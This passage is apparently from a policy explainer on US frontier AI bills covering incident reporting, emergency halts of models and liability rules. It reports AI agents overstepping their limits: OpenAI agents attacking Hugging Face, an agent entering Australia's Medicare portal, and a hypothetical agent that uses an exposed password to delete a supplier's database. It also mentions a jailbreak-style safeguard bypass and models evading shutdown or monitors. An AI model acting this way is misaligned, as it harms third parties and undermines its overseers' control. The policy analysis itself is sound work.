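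That estimate depends on the group's own assumptions and has little bearing on the FRONTIER Act. Section 9 would leave many kinds of state AI law in place, and the three frontier laws are already similar. A developer that files one incident report within 72 hours can meet the deadline in all three states. Compliance would cost more if more states passed conflicting frontier laws.

Bullock doubts that a state could run a complex audit program, which is a better argument for federal rules. He would accept losing the three frontier laws in return for strong federal duties on the same subjects. But he opposed the June draft because it would also have blocked laws that states might pass through 2029, when the risks could be greater and Congress might be unable to act.

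States have acted when Congress could not. The June draft copied some of its transparency rules almost word for word from California's. State authority has defenders in both parties. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. The Republican governors of Florida and Arkansas, Ron DeSantis and Sarah Huckabee Sanders, opposed a later attempt to override state laws, according to IAPP's *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam*.

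The choice depends partly on how well the federal office would do its job. If the Under Secretary enforced the rules firmly, state versions would add little. But the halt to CAISI's reports shows that a White House can quickly stop a federal body from reporting, and after *Slaughter* Congress has fewer ways to prevent that. A federal floor would let states keep enforcing their own rules if the federal office stopped, though it would duplicate some paperwork.

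### State attorneys general

Even Section 9 would leave the states a role in enforcement. A state attorney general could sign up to receive incident reports, developers' summaries of risks from internal use, and licensed auditors' findings. An auditor could also refer a violation directly to the states that had signed up. Any of them could then sue for the federal fines or ask a court to order the developer to comply. If a developer blacked out too much of an audit report, the attorney general could ask the Under Secretary to review the redactions, and the Under Secretary would have 30 days to decide.

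Voters elect the attorney general in 43 states, including California, New York and Illinois, so these officials do not owe their jobs to the president. If the US Justice Department ignored a violation, a state attorney general could still bring a case. But once the department sued a company, no state could start a case over the same violations, and any state case already under way would have to wait. A cheap federal settlement that permanently resolved the claims could therefore end a stronger state case.

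State participation would also depend on the Under Secretary. Under the bill, attorneys general sign up through federal regulations that the Under Secretary "may" write, with no deadline. An Under Secretary who did not want the states involved could choose not to write the regulations, and the states would probably have to ask a court whether they could sign up anyway.

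## How would it learn of incidents, and when could it stop a model?

No federal law yet requires a developer to tell the government when its model breaks into someone else's computers. The FRONTIER Act would give developers 72 hours to report such an incident to the Commerce Department, but would not require them to tell the victim. It would also let the Secretary of Commerce halt a model for up to 45 days before a court could review most objections. A second House bill would let Homeland Security shut down a model, but only after an incident. Anthropic has drafted a bill that would leave the decision to a judge.

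### What a developer would have to report

The FRONTIER Act lists four kinds of critical safety incident: tampering with or theft of a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. Deception counts only if it shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

The federal bill would cover many more near misses than California's SB 53, which counts a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone. But the U.S. House text doesn't define "loss of control". If an agent attacked a company as an unexpected way to finish its assigned task, the developer could argue that the agent was following its instructions badly and was never out of control.

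Ordinary misuse is a larger gap. If a criminal uses a model to shut down a hospital's computers, none of the four categories applies unless the attack does enough harm to count as a catastrophe. Commerce might hear about an agent that left its test environment and harmed nobody, but not about a customer who used a model to carry out a successful attack.

Even developers in the lowest tier would have to report an incident within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe that it has occurred. The June draft allowed 15 days, as *Congress moves at tech pace* notes. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours. The public can file reports too, but the Under Secretary has to review only those from developers.

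Very little of this would reach the public. The Under Secretary would limit the reports to staff who need them, and the yearly summary for Congress would not name the companies. The bill has no procedure for warning other developers in the meantime. If one company's agents escaped from a kind of test environment that its competitors also used, the competitors might not learn of it for months.

Developers may also hesitate to report incidents because state attorneys general who sign up to receive the reports can sue over violations they reveal. In aviation, pilots who report an unintentional violation within 10 days to a confidential system run by NASA can generally avoid a penalty, though the protection does not cover accidents or crimes. A similar rule for AI could encourage developers to report near misses without excusing serious harm.

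### Two incidents as tests

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, from 11 to 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to its August technical report, OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. It announced this the next day. The agents ran on one of OpenAI's GPT models and an unreleased model, and the attack began during an internal test of their hacking ability, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). METR later investigated and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part.

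If this was a loss of control, the FRONTIER Act would have required a report by 23 July. OpenAI publicly disclosed the attack two days before that, so the deadline would have made little difference. Most of the delay was the week between the end of the attack and OpenAI's discovery that it was responsible. A reporting deadline cannot shorten that week, but a duty to monitor agents during tests might. Because of the attack, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wants to add language on containing AI systems to the bill (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*).

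Australia's government took much longer to learn of the second incident. An AI agent entered a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance program, on 18 June, and the government was not told until 10 September, 84 days later. If the developer had known at once, the FRONTIER Act would have required it to report to the US Commerce Department by 21 June. The bill would not have required anyone to tell Australia, and its confidentiality rules might have made officials reluctant to pass the report on. Congress could fix this by requiring developers to warn the affected organization by the same deadline.

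The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would allow more time, giving a company 15 days to report an incident to Homeland Security. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House* (2026) notes that the bill excludes events in "red-teaming or other structured testing" and covers only systems that a company offers to others. OpenAI could cite both limits. But the bill describes red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and an attack on a real company is hard to describe that way. The GPT model might also count as a system offered to others, even if the unreleased model did not.

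| Rule | Time allowed | Hugging Face | Medicare, if the developer knew at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | 72 hours | 23 July, if it was a loss of control | 21 June, on the same condition |
| AI Kill Switch Act | 15 days | 4 August, if the testing exclusion does not apply | 3 July, on the same condition |
| California SB 53 | 15 days | Probably no report unless someone was hurt | Probably no report unless someone was hurt |

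Anthropic's draft would also require developers to report critical safety incidents to Commerce, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous*. In the European Union, the code of practice gives developers 5 days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. The European Commission's guidelines also treat such breaches as reportable, but the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that neither document binds companies or courts.

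### Investigating without assigning blame

A developer's first report will often be incomplete or wrong, so someone has to establish what happened. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) must do this for civil aircraft accidents. It cannot fine anyone, and victims cannot use its reports as evidence when they sue for damages, so companies have less reason to treat its investigators as opponents. Manufacturers and airlines supply experts to the investigation, but the board keeps their lawyers out and writes the conclusions itself.

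This approach would suit AI in some ways. Only OpenAI's staff fully understood the system in which its agents were running, so an outside investigator would have needed their help. But the NTSB often takes a year or more to finish a report, and by then a developer may have replaced the model. METR published its findings on the Hugging Face attack on 26 August, about six weeks after the attack ended. METR worked much faster than the NTSB usually does, but OpenAI had no legal duty to give METR access.

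In November, Representatives Morgan Luttrell, a Texas Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, proposed something closer to the NTSB. Their ROOT CAUSE Act would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, to investigate major cyber incidents, including those linked to AI. According to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*, the board could not issue rules, and nobody would face civil or criminal liability on the basis of its findings. Unlike the NTSB, it would open an investigation only after a majority vote, so a board friendly to a company could decline to investigate that company's incidents.

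An administration can easily end this kind of work, as happened with an earlier board. The Biden administration created the Cyber Safety Review Board by executive order in 2022. In 2024 the board found that Microsoft could have prevented a Chinese intrusion into officials' email. The Department of Homeland Security dismissed the board's members in January 2025, while they were investigating Chinese attacks on American telephone companies. A statute would make the ROOT CAUSE board harder to abolish, but the board would still be part of an agency that the president controls.

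The FRONTIER Act has no such board. After an incident, the Under Secretary could order a new assessment of a company in the top tier, but a licensed auditor would carry it out. The bill also does not require developers to save an agent's activity logs after an incident, and without them an investigator might be unable to reconstruct what the agent did. The Kill Switch Act would make a company preserve its model's weights and activity data, but only after Homeland Security issued an order. It would also let the department demand documents and testimony. In the House, a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus plans to use its members' contacts to look into the causes of incidents, according to Lau and colleagues, but it cannot compel anyone to answer.

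### Stopping Claude Fable 5

The government can stop a model without a law designed for the purpose, as the export controls of June 2026 show. On 12 June, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said that officials acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. The bypass let the model find software flaws and show how to exploit them.

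The order did not cover Americans, but Anthropic told Roll Call that it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. The suspension lasted 19 days.

Bullock objects that the government had to improvise with powers of doubtful legality and gave Anthropic no due process. He takes no position on whether the order was wise, because that depends on how serious the flaw was. The Cato Institute also objects that officials gave the public no explanation. Export controls were also a poor fit, because a bypass is dangerous whether the person using it is American or foreign. An order to repair the safeguard would have addressed the problem more directly.

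### The FRONTIER Act's emergency order

An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act could cover a model's training and internal use as well as its release. The Secretary of Commerce could also issue a narrower order that blocks only some users, switches off one use, or allows the model to run only with certain safeguards. The order must explain the danger, the conditions for lifting the order, and any repair that would remove the risk.

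The Secretary first issues a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary judgment. The company normally gets notice beforehand and a chance to respond and fix the problem. If the Secretary decides the danger leaves no time for this, the order can take effect first, but the Secretary must explain that decision in writing.

If Commerce serves a provisional order on the imagined company on 1 June, the company has until 11 June to request a hearing. The Secretary must hold the hearing and decide within 30 days of the request. A Commerce official may run the hearing, where the department must show "adequate evidence" for the order. The bill does not define that phrase, but federal contracting rules use it to mean enough information to support a reasonable belief, which is a lower standard than "more likely than not".

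The provisional order lapses after 45 days, on 16 July, or sooner if the Secretary reaches a decision on the hearing before that date. To keep the model off the market, the Secretary must issue a final order before the provisional one lapses, with a full written finding. A final order lasts 90 days, so one issued on 15 July would run until 13 October. The Secretary can renew it for 90 days at a time, but must make a new finding each time, based on the facts at that point. At any stage, the company can ask the Secretary to end the order, and the Secretary has 14 days to answer.

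The order would also cover altered versions of the model and later models trained largely on its output, unless the Secretary decided otherwise. That would stop a developer from making a small change and releasing the same system under a new name. An order would be much less effective against an open-weight model that people had already copied.

The company can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. The court must set a schedule within 10 days, but the order stays in force unless the judge suspends it. The judge reviews whether the Secretary acted lawfully and reasonably, which is easier for the government to show than that the model is dangerous. A company that defied the order could face fines of up to $10 million a day, and people who willfully broke it could go to prison for up to 10 years.

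Before the final order, a court could hear only constitutional claims. If the Secretary let a provisional order lapse without issuing a final one, no court could ever rule on whether there had been enough evidence for it. A 45-day halt to all sales would cost the imagined company about $330 million at its average revenue. The Secretary could not repeat the order on the same facts, but the company might already have been harmed if a competitor had launched a rival model during the halt.

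### Homeland Security or a judge

Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. The bill would require companies to be able to stop a model, cut off users and shut the whole system down. It would cover systems whose training used more than $100 million of computing, if the company earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. The Homeland Security Secretary, acting through CISA's director, could order a shutdown or a milder step after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence.

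Before giving an order, the Secretary must determine that a covered incident "has occurred". A covered incident can be unintended harm that involves at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage, which is far below the FRONTIER Act's threshold. It can also be an event that harms no one, such as a model interfering with an instruction to shut down or hiding its actions from a monitor. Homeland Security could therefore respond to an early warning that would not meet the FRONTIER Act's standard. But if a laboratory test showed that a model could help someone make a pathogen, the department would have to wait for a covered incident outside the test before giving an order.

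The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider and 60 days to go to a federal appeals court. The U.S. House of Representatives text sets no end date for a shutdown order. It also defines loss of control as a model pursuing any goal its developer or operator did not intend, which is so broad that it might include an assistant booking the wrong kind of meeting. Orders must be proportionate, which offers some protection against a drastic response to a small error.

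Anthropic confirmed in October that it was circulating its own draft bill. Under the draft, the government could stop a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. The FRONTIER Act also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Only the Commerce Department could seek a suspension, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C.

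| Bill | Who decides | Could it have stopped Fable 5 in June? | Could it have stopped OpenAI's agents in July? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Secretary | Yes, if the bypass created a large enough risk | Yes, on the same condition, including internal use |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security Secretary | Only after an incident outside testing | Only if the attack fell outside the testing exclusion |
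| Anthropic's draft | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | Only if a judge found a major cyberattack imminent | Only if a judge found that the risk was large and imminent |

Bullock called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic has an interest in a judicial check because the administration barred it from the Pentagon in February and forced the June suspension. It also objected to giving Commerce an ongoing injunction power in a Senate draft by John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, according to sources cited by Punchbowl and relayed in Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*. A judge could act quickly, since federal courts can issue temporary restraining orders within hours, sometimes before hearing from the other side. It would be harder for the judge to evaluate technical and perhaps classified evidence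 on the same day.

### What would count as imminent?

The FRONTIER Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk as one that is foreseeable and material. Read literally, the definition requires the risk to exist now, but the disaster could be months away. If a model had a 1 percent chance per year of enabling an attack that kills more than 50 people, the chance during a 90-day order would be about 0.25 percent. Under the literal reading, a Secretary could call that a present risk and suspend the model. A company would reply that "imminent" must mean more than this, because in ordinary English an imminent disaster is about to happen. A court would then have to choose between the two readings.

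Some evidence would satisfy either reading, such as evidence that thieves had stolen the weights of a model that testers knew could help make a pathogen, or that agents were spreading through hospital networks and their developer could not stop them. The imagined company's model is a harder case, because its safeguards usually hold and it has broken into only a test network. An order would be easier to justify if criminals were already sharing a reliable way around the safeguards.

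The Hugging Face attack falls in between. It caused far less than $1 billion in damage, but it showed that hundreds of agents could attack a real company without permission. Commerce might have argued that the next attack could be far worse. To prove that, it would have needed evidence of what the agents could do to a power grid or a hospital, and an attack on a software company provides little of that.

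The bill requires a technical assessment before a final order only if the Secretary has already published methods for such assessments. This creates a perverse incentive not to publish any, since the Secretary could then issue final orders without an assessment. Congress could require Commerce to publish its methods by a fixed date, with an exception for unforeseen dangers.

Waiting for strong evidence can also be deadly. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, an internal Federal Aviation Administration analysis estimated that, without a fix, the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency had the legal power to ground the aircraft, but it judged the risk acceptable for a few months and let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. A second crash, in Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 157 people, and the agency grounded the aircraft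 three days later.

An AI emergency could leave much less time. The attack on Hugging Face lasted three days and ended a week before OpenAI identified its agents as the attackers. No official could have ordered the company to stop an attack it did not know about. After identifying the agents, OpenAI moved to contain them itself, so an order would have added little. Emergency powers are more useful when a developer disputes the danger or wants to keep running a model whose last incident revealed a continuing problem.

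### Orders against a disfavored company

A standard loose enough to allow early action also gives an administration more room to punish a company it dislikes. Researchers had found a real flaw, so the suspension of Fable 5 does not prove that the administration was punishing Anthropic. But the two were already in dispute, and without a published finding, outsiders could not judge whether Commerce would have treated a favored company the same way.

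The FRONTIER Act would make such an order easier to challenge, but it might not have shortened the 19-day suspension in June, because a provisional order could last more than twice that long. The Secretary would have to send a provisional order to Congress but would not have to publish it.

The bill might not prevent another order like the one in June. It would bar every other federal restriction based on imminent catastrophic risk, including one from the president. But if officials cited a different reason, such as a general need to keep advanced technology from foreigners, they could argue that export controls were still available. Anthropic's draft appears to close more of this gap by prohibiting other agencies from suspending a model at all, but those agencies would then be unable to act if Commerce failed to go to court.

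Congress could allow a quick order followed by an early court review, as American surveillance law already does. In an emergency, the Attorney General can authorize foreign-intelligence surveillance without a court order but must apply for one within seven days. Under a similar rule, Commerce could stop a model the same day and then have a week to bring its evidence to a judge.

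## Who should pay when an AI system causes harm?

American courts can already order a developer or a deployer to pay for harm from an AI system, but they have not settled how to divide the cost when an AI agent does something nobody asked it to do. Three proposals in Congress would make developers pay a larger share. None of them fully deals with a disaster that costs more than the company is worth. A company that would go bankrupt in such a disaster would pay for only part of the damage, so it has too little reason to spend money on prevention. Compulsory insurance, extra damages for near misses and an industry fund might each help, but someone would first have to estimate the risk.

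### One loss under three rules

Suppose the imagined developer releases its model and a freight company uses it as an agent. An employee asks the agent to collect fuel prices from suppliers. One supplier's website blocks the agent, so it uses a password left exposed online, enters the supplier's server and deletes a billing database. The supplier loses $10 million. The developer's tests had shown the agent using stray passwords in 2% of runs, but the developer had not installed a filter that would have stopped this. The freight company had switched off a setting that makes the agent ask before changing anything. OpenAI has told dozens of outside parties about similar behavior by its agents, including the use of exposed passwords, according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026).

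Negligence makes people pay for harm they cause through carelessness. The supplier would have to show that the developer owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions and so caused an injury that the law recognizes (Keith, 2026, *Panel*). American courts often use a test from a 1947 opinion by Judge Learned Hand, under which omitting a precaution is careless if it costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent. If the filter cost $1 million a year and would have prevented $15 million of damage, the developer was careless. A jury might assign 70 percent of the fault to the developer and 30 percent to the freight company, so the developer would owe $7 million and the freight company $3 million. The employee gave an ordinary instruction and would probably owe nothing.

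The supplier might still lose, because courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses and disagree about whether deleted data counts as damaged property.

Product liability depends more on what a company sold than on how it behaved. A product can be defective because of a manufacturing fault, a bad design or inadequate warnings. To decide whether a design is defective, many American courts ask whether a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk. The supplier could argue that the missing filter was a design defect and claim the whole $10 million from the developer. The freight company did not sell the agent, so the supplier would have to sue it for negligence.

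Strict liability makes a company pay even if it took every reasonable precaution. Courts already apply it to unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting. Lawyers often call product liability "strict" too, but there the victim must still prove a defect. If a statute made developers strictly liable for their agents, the developer would owe the supplier $10 million even if it had installed the filter and the agent had found a way around it.

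| What happened | Negligence | Product liability | Strict liability for developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, and the freight company switched off approvals | Developer and freight company share the loss | Developer pays | Developer pays |
| Good filter, but the freight company switched off approvals | Freight company pays | Supplier probably bears the loss | Developer pays, and may recover some from the freight company |
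| Both companies took reasonable care | Supplier bears the loss | Supplier bears the loss unless a better design was available | Developer pays |
| The employee told the agent to break in | Employee pays, and perhaps either company if it was careless | Developer pays only if a better design would have blocked a foreseeable misuse | Depends on whether the statute exempts deliberate misuse |

Strict liability is most appealing when the victim is a stranger like the supplier, who never chose the product and cannot see how the developer trained it. It also spares courts from having to define reasonable care in a field with few settled practices. But a customer has less reason to be careful if the developer always pays. A negligence rule gives both the developer and the customer a reason to take care, but it leaves some victims with nothing.

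### What courts have decided

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that safety comes from making sure "creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). On 9 October the Super Intelligence Force warned developers to disclose incidents at once and remedy any harm. It did not specify what would happen to a company that refused (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*).

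Existing law may not support that policy. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, lets victims sue if they have lost at least $5,000, but generally only over intentional access without permission. In the freight example, neither company intended a break-in. Stanciuc reports that Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warned that an agent might do something that would be a crime if a human did it, yet no one would be responsible under existing law. That is probably true of some hacking claims, but it is less true of negligence claims, which don't require intent.

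A company that uses an AI agent cannot easily blame the software. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, treats a computer program as a tool of the person using it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own wrong answer. Both sources would help the supplier more in a claim against the freight company than in one against the developer.

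A federal court in Florida helped claims against developers in May 2025, when it refused to dismiss product liability claims in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case a mother brought against the chatbot company after her son's suicide. The defendants argued that a chatbot is a service, not a product. Moody's explains in *Section 230 immunity for AI chatbot lawsuits 2026* that the court rejected this argument because her claims concerned design features, such as the lack of age checks, and not the ideas in the chatbot's messages. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot was defective. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California let a job applicant argue that the vendor of AI hiring software was liable for discrimination as the employers' agent. Both rulings allowed claims to continue but did not decide whether the companies were liable.

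Newer suits also target developers. *St. Clair v. X.AI* concerns sexualized images that a chatbot made from a woman's photographs. The suit names the chatbot's maker but none of the users who requested the images, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?* (2026). Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and Sam Altman personally in June 2026. National Law Review's *Florida Just Pulled the Pin on AI Liability* (2026) lists negligence, strict liability and public nuisance among the claims. A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, has sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law over break-ins by the company's AI agents.

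Contracts can move the loss again. Dickinson Wright notes that one large AI provider's updated terms make business customers "solely responsible" for the system's mistakes. Such a term does not bind the supplier, which never signed it. But if the contract also required the freight company to cover claims by outsiders, the developer could recover from the freight company what it paid the supplier.

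### Three bills

Senators Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Josh Hawley introduced the *AI LEAD Act* in September 2025. It would let individuals, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General sue in federal court over harm from any AI system. The bill covers careless design, inadequate warnings, broken promises about the product, and dangerous defects for which the developer would pay even if it had taken all possible care. It counts financial loss as harm, which would remove one of the supplier's main obstacles. It also counts "unexpected skills or behaviors" as part of a product's design, so a developer could not defend itself by saying it never built the agent to use stolen passwords.

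A deployer would be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. Switching off an approval setting that the developer provided would probably count as neither, so the freight company could have the case against it dismissed if the developer was in court and able to pay. The bill would also void contract terms that unreasonably limit liability, and states could keep stronger protections. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, put similar liability rules into a much longer draft in March 2026. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) objects that the AI LEAD Act would make developers and deployers divert time and money from keeping America's lead in AI to taking precautions. The bill does reach far beyond frontier models, since its definition of an AI system is broad enough to include a small firm's sales-forecasting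 software.

Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. The bill covers only hacking. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, a developer would face civil and criminal liability if it knew or had reason to know that its agent could hack but did not install reasonable safeguards. An operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly caused damage. This would close much of the gap that Weil describes. In the freight example, the test results would be strong evidence against the developer. The freight company could reply that it knew it was running an agent but had no reason to expect a break-in. Keith reports that experts at a congressional panel in October warned against assuming that a developer had criminal intent just because its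 agent broke the law.

Representative Lori Trahan's Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act is the strictest of the three. She released it as a discussion draft on 7 October, according to Targeted News Service. Stanciuc reports that developers would be responsible for harm by their agents even if they had taken reasonable care. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, adds that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue. The supplier is such a third party, and it could recover damages without learning anything about the developer's tests or filters.

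The two Senate bills expire with this Congress on 3 January, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Crowell & Moring expect cybersecurity to be a priority for the new Congress and list the hacking bill and the CLAIM Act among the bills it could use to address the issue. Support for AI liability rules extends beyond critics of the industry. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, called for such rules in November, according to Lau and colleagues.

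### Europe's new directive

The European Union has gone further than Congress. Its revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. A claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence and may presume a defect if it refuses. They can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right. A manufacturer remains liable for defects that its own updates introduce after release, which matters for models that developers keep retraining.

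Yet the directive would not help the fuel supplier. Only individuals can claim under it, and it does not cover damage to data or property used only for professional purposes. A business would have to rely on a contract or national negligence law. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make negligence claims over AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. Most EU countries also let a manufacturer escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. A developer might use that defense for a behavior that appears without warning, though this would be harder after a government tester has published an example of the behavior.

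### When the harm exceeds the company's worth

All these rules depend on the liable party being able to pay. Suppose a developer worth $5 billion has a 0.1 percent chance this year of causing $100 billion in harm. The expected harm is $100 million. But the developer cannot pay more than it is worth, so its expected payment is 0.1 percent of $5 billion, or $5 million.

A precaution that costs $20 million and halves the risk would save society $50 million on average, so it is worth taking. Under strict liability, it would save the developer only $2.5 million. Under negligence, it would save the developer its entire expected liability of $5 million, because a developer that took the precaution would owe nothing if disaster struck anyway. Both savings are far below $20 million, so neither rule makes the precaution worth its cost to the developer. Steven Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem*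 (1986) analyzes how liability loses its deterrent effect when those who cause harm can't pay for all of it.

| What the developer could pay | Precaution's value to it under strict liability | Precaution's value to it under negligence |
|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | $2.5 million | $5 million |
| $20 billion | $10 million | $20 million |
| $40 billion | $20 million | $40 million |
| $100 billion | $50 million | $100 million |

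In this example, strict liability would make the precaution worth buying only for a developer with at least $40 billion in assets. Under a negligence rule, $20 billion would be enough if the developer expected a court to find it careless for omitting the precaution. The largest AI companies may be worth more than that, but market value overstates what victims could collect because much of it is hoped-for profits, which a catastrophe would destroy.

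A company that cannot pay its victims cannot pay fines either. Prison sentences don't depend on a company's ability to pay, which is one argument for the criminal penalties in the Hawley and Murphy bill. Under the AI LEAD Act, the deployer could instead owe whatever an insolvent developer would have owed. That would encourage customers to choose developers with money or insurance, but it could also bankrupt a hospital that had used the model as intended.

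### Compulsory insurance

If the law required $100 billion of cover, a fair premium would be about $100 million a year, plus the insurer's costs. The precaution would cut the premium by $50 million, so the developer would spend $20 million on it. The amount of cover matters because, with a $10 billion policy, the precaution would cut the premium by only $5 million and the developer would still skip it.

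No insurer could easily sell the larger policy. Insurers paid about $100 billion in today's money for Hurricane Katrina, one of the costliest events they have ever covered, but that was spread over many companies and more than a million claims. Insurers manage hurricane risk partly by also covering houses that the same storm will not reach. AI risks are harder to spread, because different companies' systems may share the same flaw, and they are hard to price because the technology changes so fast, as experts told the October panel. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

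Supporters hope that insurers would also inspect developers and refuse to cover reckless ones. Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argue in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that insurers do this much less than advocates claim, because raising premiums or excluding the risk is often easier. An AI insurer would also need access to models and to people who can test them. A government agency could lower the cost of this testing by sharing its own results.

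### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil proposes a different remedy, punitive damages, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). A developer that could not pay for a catastrophe can often pay for a smaller accident with the same cause, so Weil argues that courts should add them in the smaller case to reflect the larger harm the developer risked.

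In the example, $95 million of the $100 million in expected harm falls on victims the developer could never repay. Suppose the same weakness has a 5 percent chance of causing an accident like the supplier's. Punitive damages for that accident would be $95 million divided by 0.05, or $1.9 billion. The developer could pay that, which would raise its expected cost to the full $100 million. A precaution that halved the danger would then be worth $50 million to the developer, the same as it is to society.

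The method fails if near misses are too rare. If the chance of one were 1 percent, the award would have to be $9.5 billion, almost twice what the developer has. The developer could pay only if the chance were at least about 2 percent.

American law is also an obstacle. Courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, so courts or legislators would have to change that rule for Weil's plan to work. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few awards of ten or more times the victim's actual loss would be constitutional. An award of $1.9 billion for a $10 million loss is 190 times the loss. And the jury would have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened, which even expert auditors would struggle to do. If it estimated 1 percent when the true figure was 0.1 percent, the award would be ten times too high.

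A testing agency would also have a harder time learning about near misses if developers expected to pay billions for each one. Incident reporting depends on companies admitting to near misses, and those developers would have a strong reason to hide them.

### The nuclear model

Congress faced a similar problem in 1957, when companies would not build nuclear power stations without protection from enormous claims. The Price-Anderson Act requires each plant site to buy the most private insurance available, now $500 million. If an accident costs more, the owner of every large reactor pays up to about $166 million per reactor, in installments. With about 95 reactors, the two layers provide roughly $16 billion. Liability is capped at that total, and Congress decides whether to provide more. The operator's insurance pays even if a supplier caused the accident, and the operator gives up most of its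 legal defenses after a serious one. Insurers paid about $71 million for the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, and the industry has never needed the second layer.

Cristian Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) recommends that frontier AI developers alone be liable for the most serious events. Victims would not have to prove fault, but liability would be capped, and developers would have to carry insurance. Victims would know whom to sue and could collect much more than a single bankrupt company could pay.

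But a shared fund would give each developer even less financial reason to take precautions than ordinary strict liability does, because competitors would pay most of the bill. If five AI companies shared a $16 billion fund equally, each would owe at most $3.2 billion after a disaster. The expected payment for the developer in the example would then be $3.2 million, and the $20 million precaution would reduce it by $1.6 million. Charging riskier companies more would help, if someone could measure the difference in risk between them.

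Pooling gives companies a reason to watch each other. After Three Mile Island, the nuclear industry set up its own body to inspect plants and compare their safety. But nuclear operators also need a federal license and have government inspectors on site, so their record is not evidence of how the fund would work without a regulator.

Critics also regard the cap as a subsidy, since the public bears the risk above it. Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated in 1990 that the cap was worth more than $20 million a year per reactor, while the Congressional Budget Office put it at about $600,000 in 2008. Estimates for AI would probably vary even more widely.

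### What government approval should mean in court

An agency that tests models or sets standards would change the outcome of these lawsuits, and Congress has to decide how. The option that protects companies most is to treat compliance as a full defense. Michigan did this for medicines from 1996 until 2024. Patients generally could not sue a drug company over a product approved by the Food and Drug Administration unless the company had misled or bribed officials. A full defense gives companies certainty and a reason to cooperate with the agency, but it leaves victims to bear the cost of the agency's mistakes. Even after a 30-day review like the one described earlier, a model could have dangers that the testers missed or never looked for.

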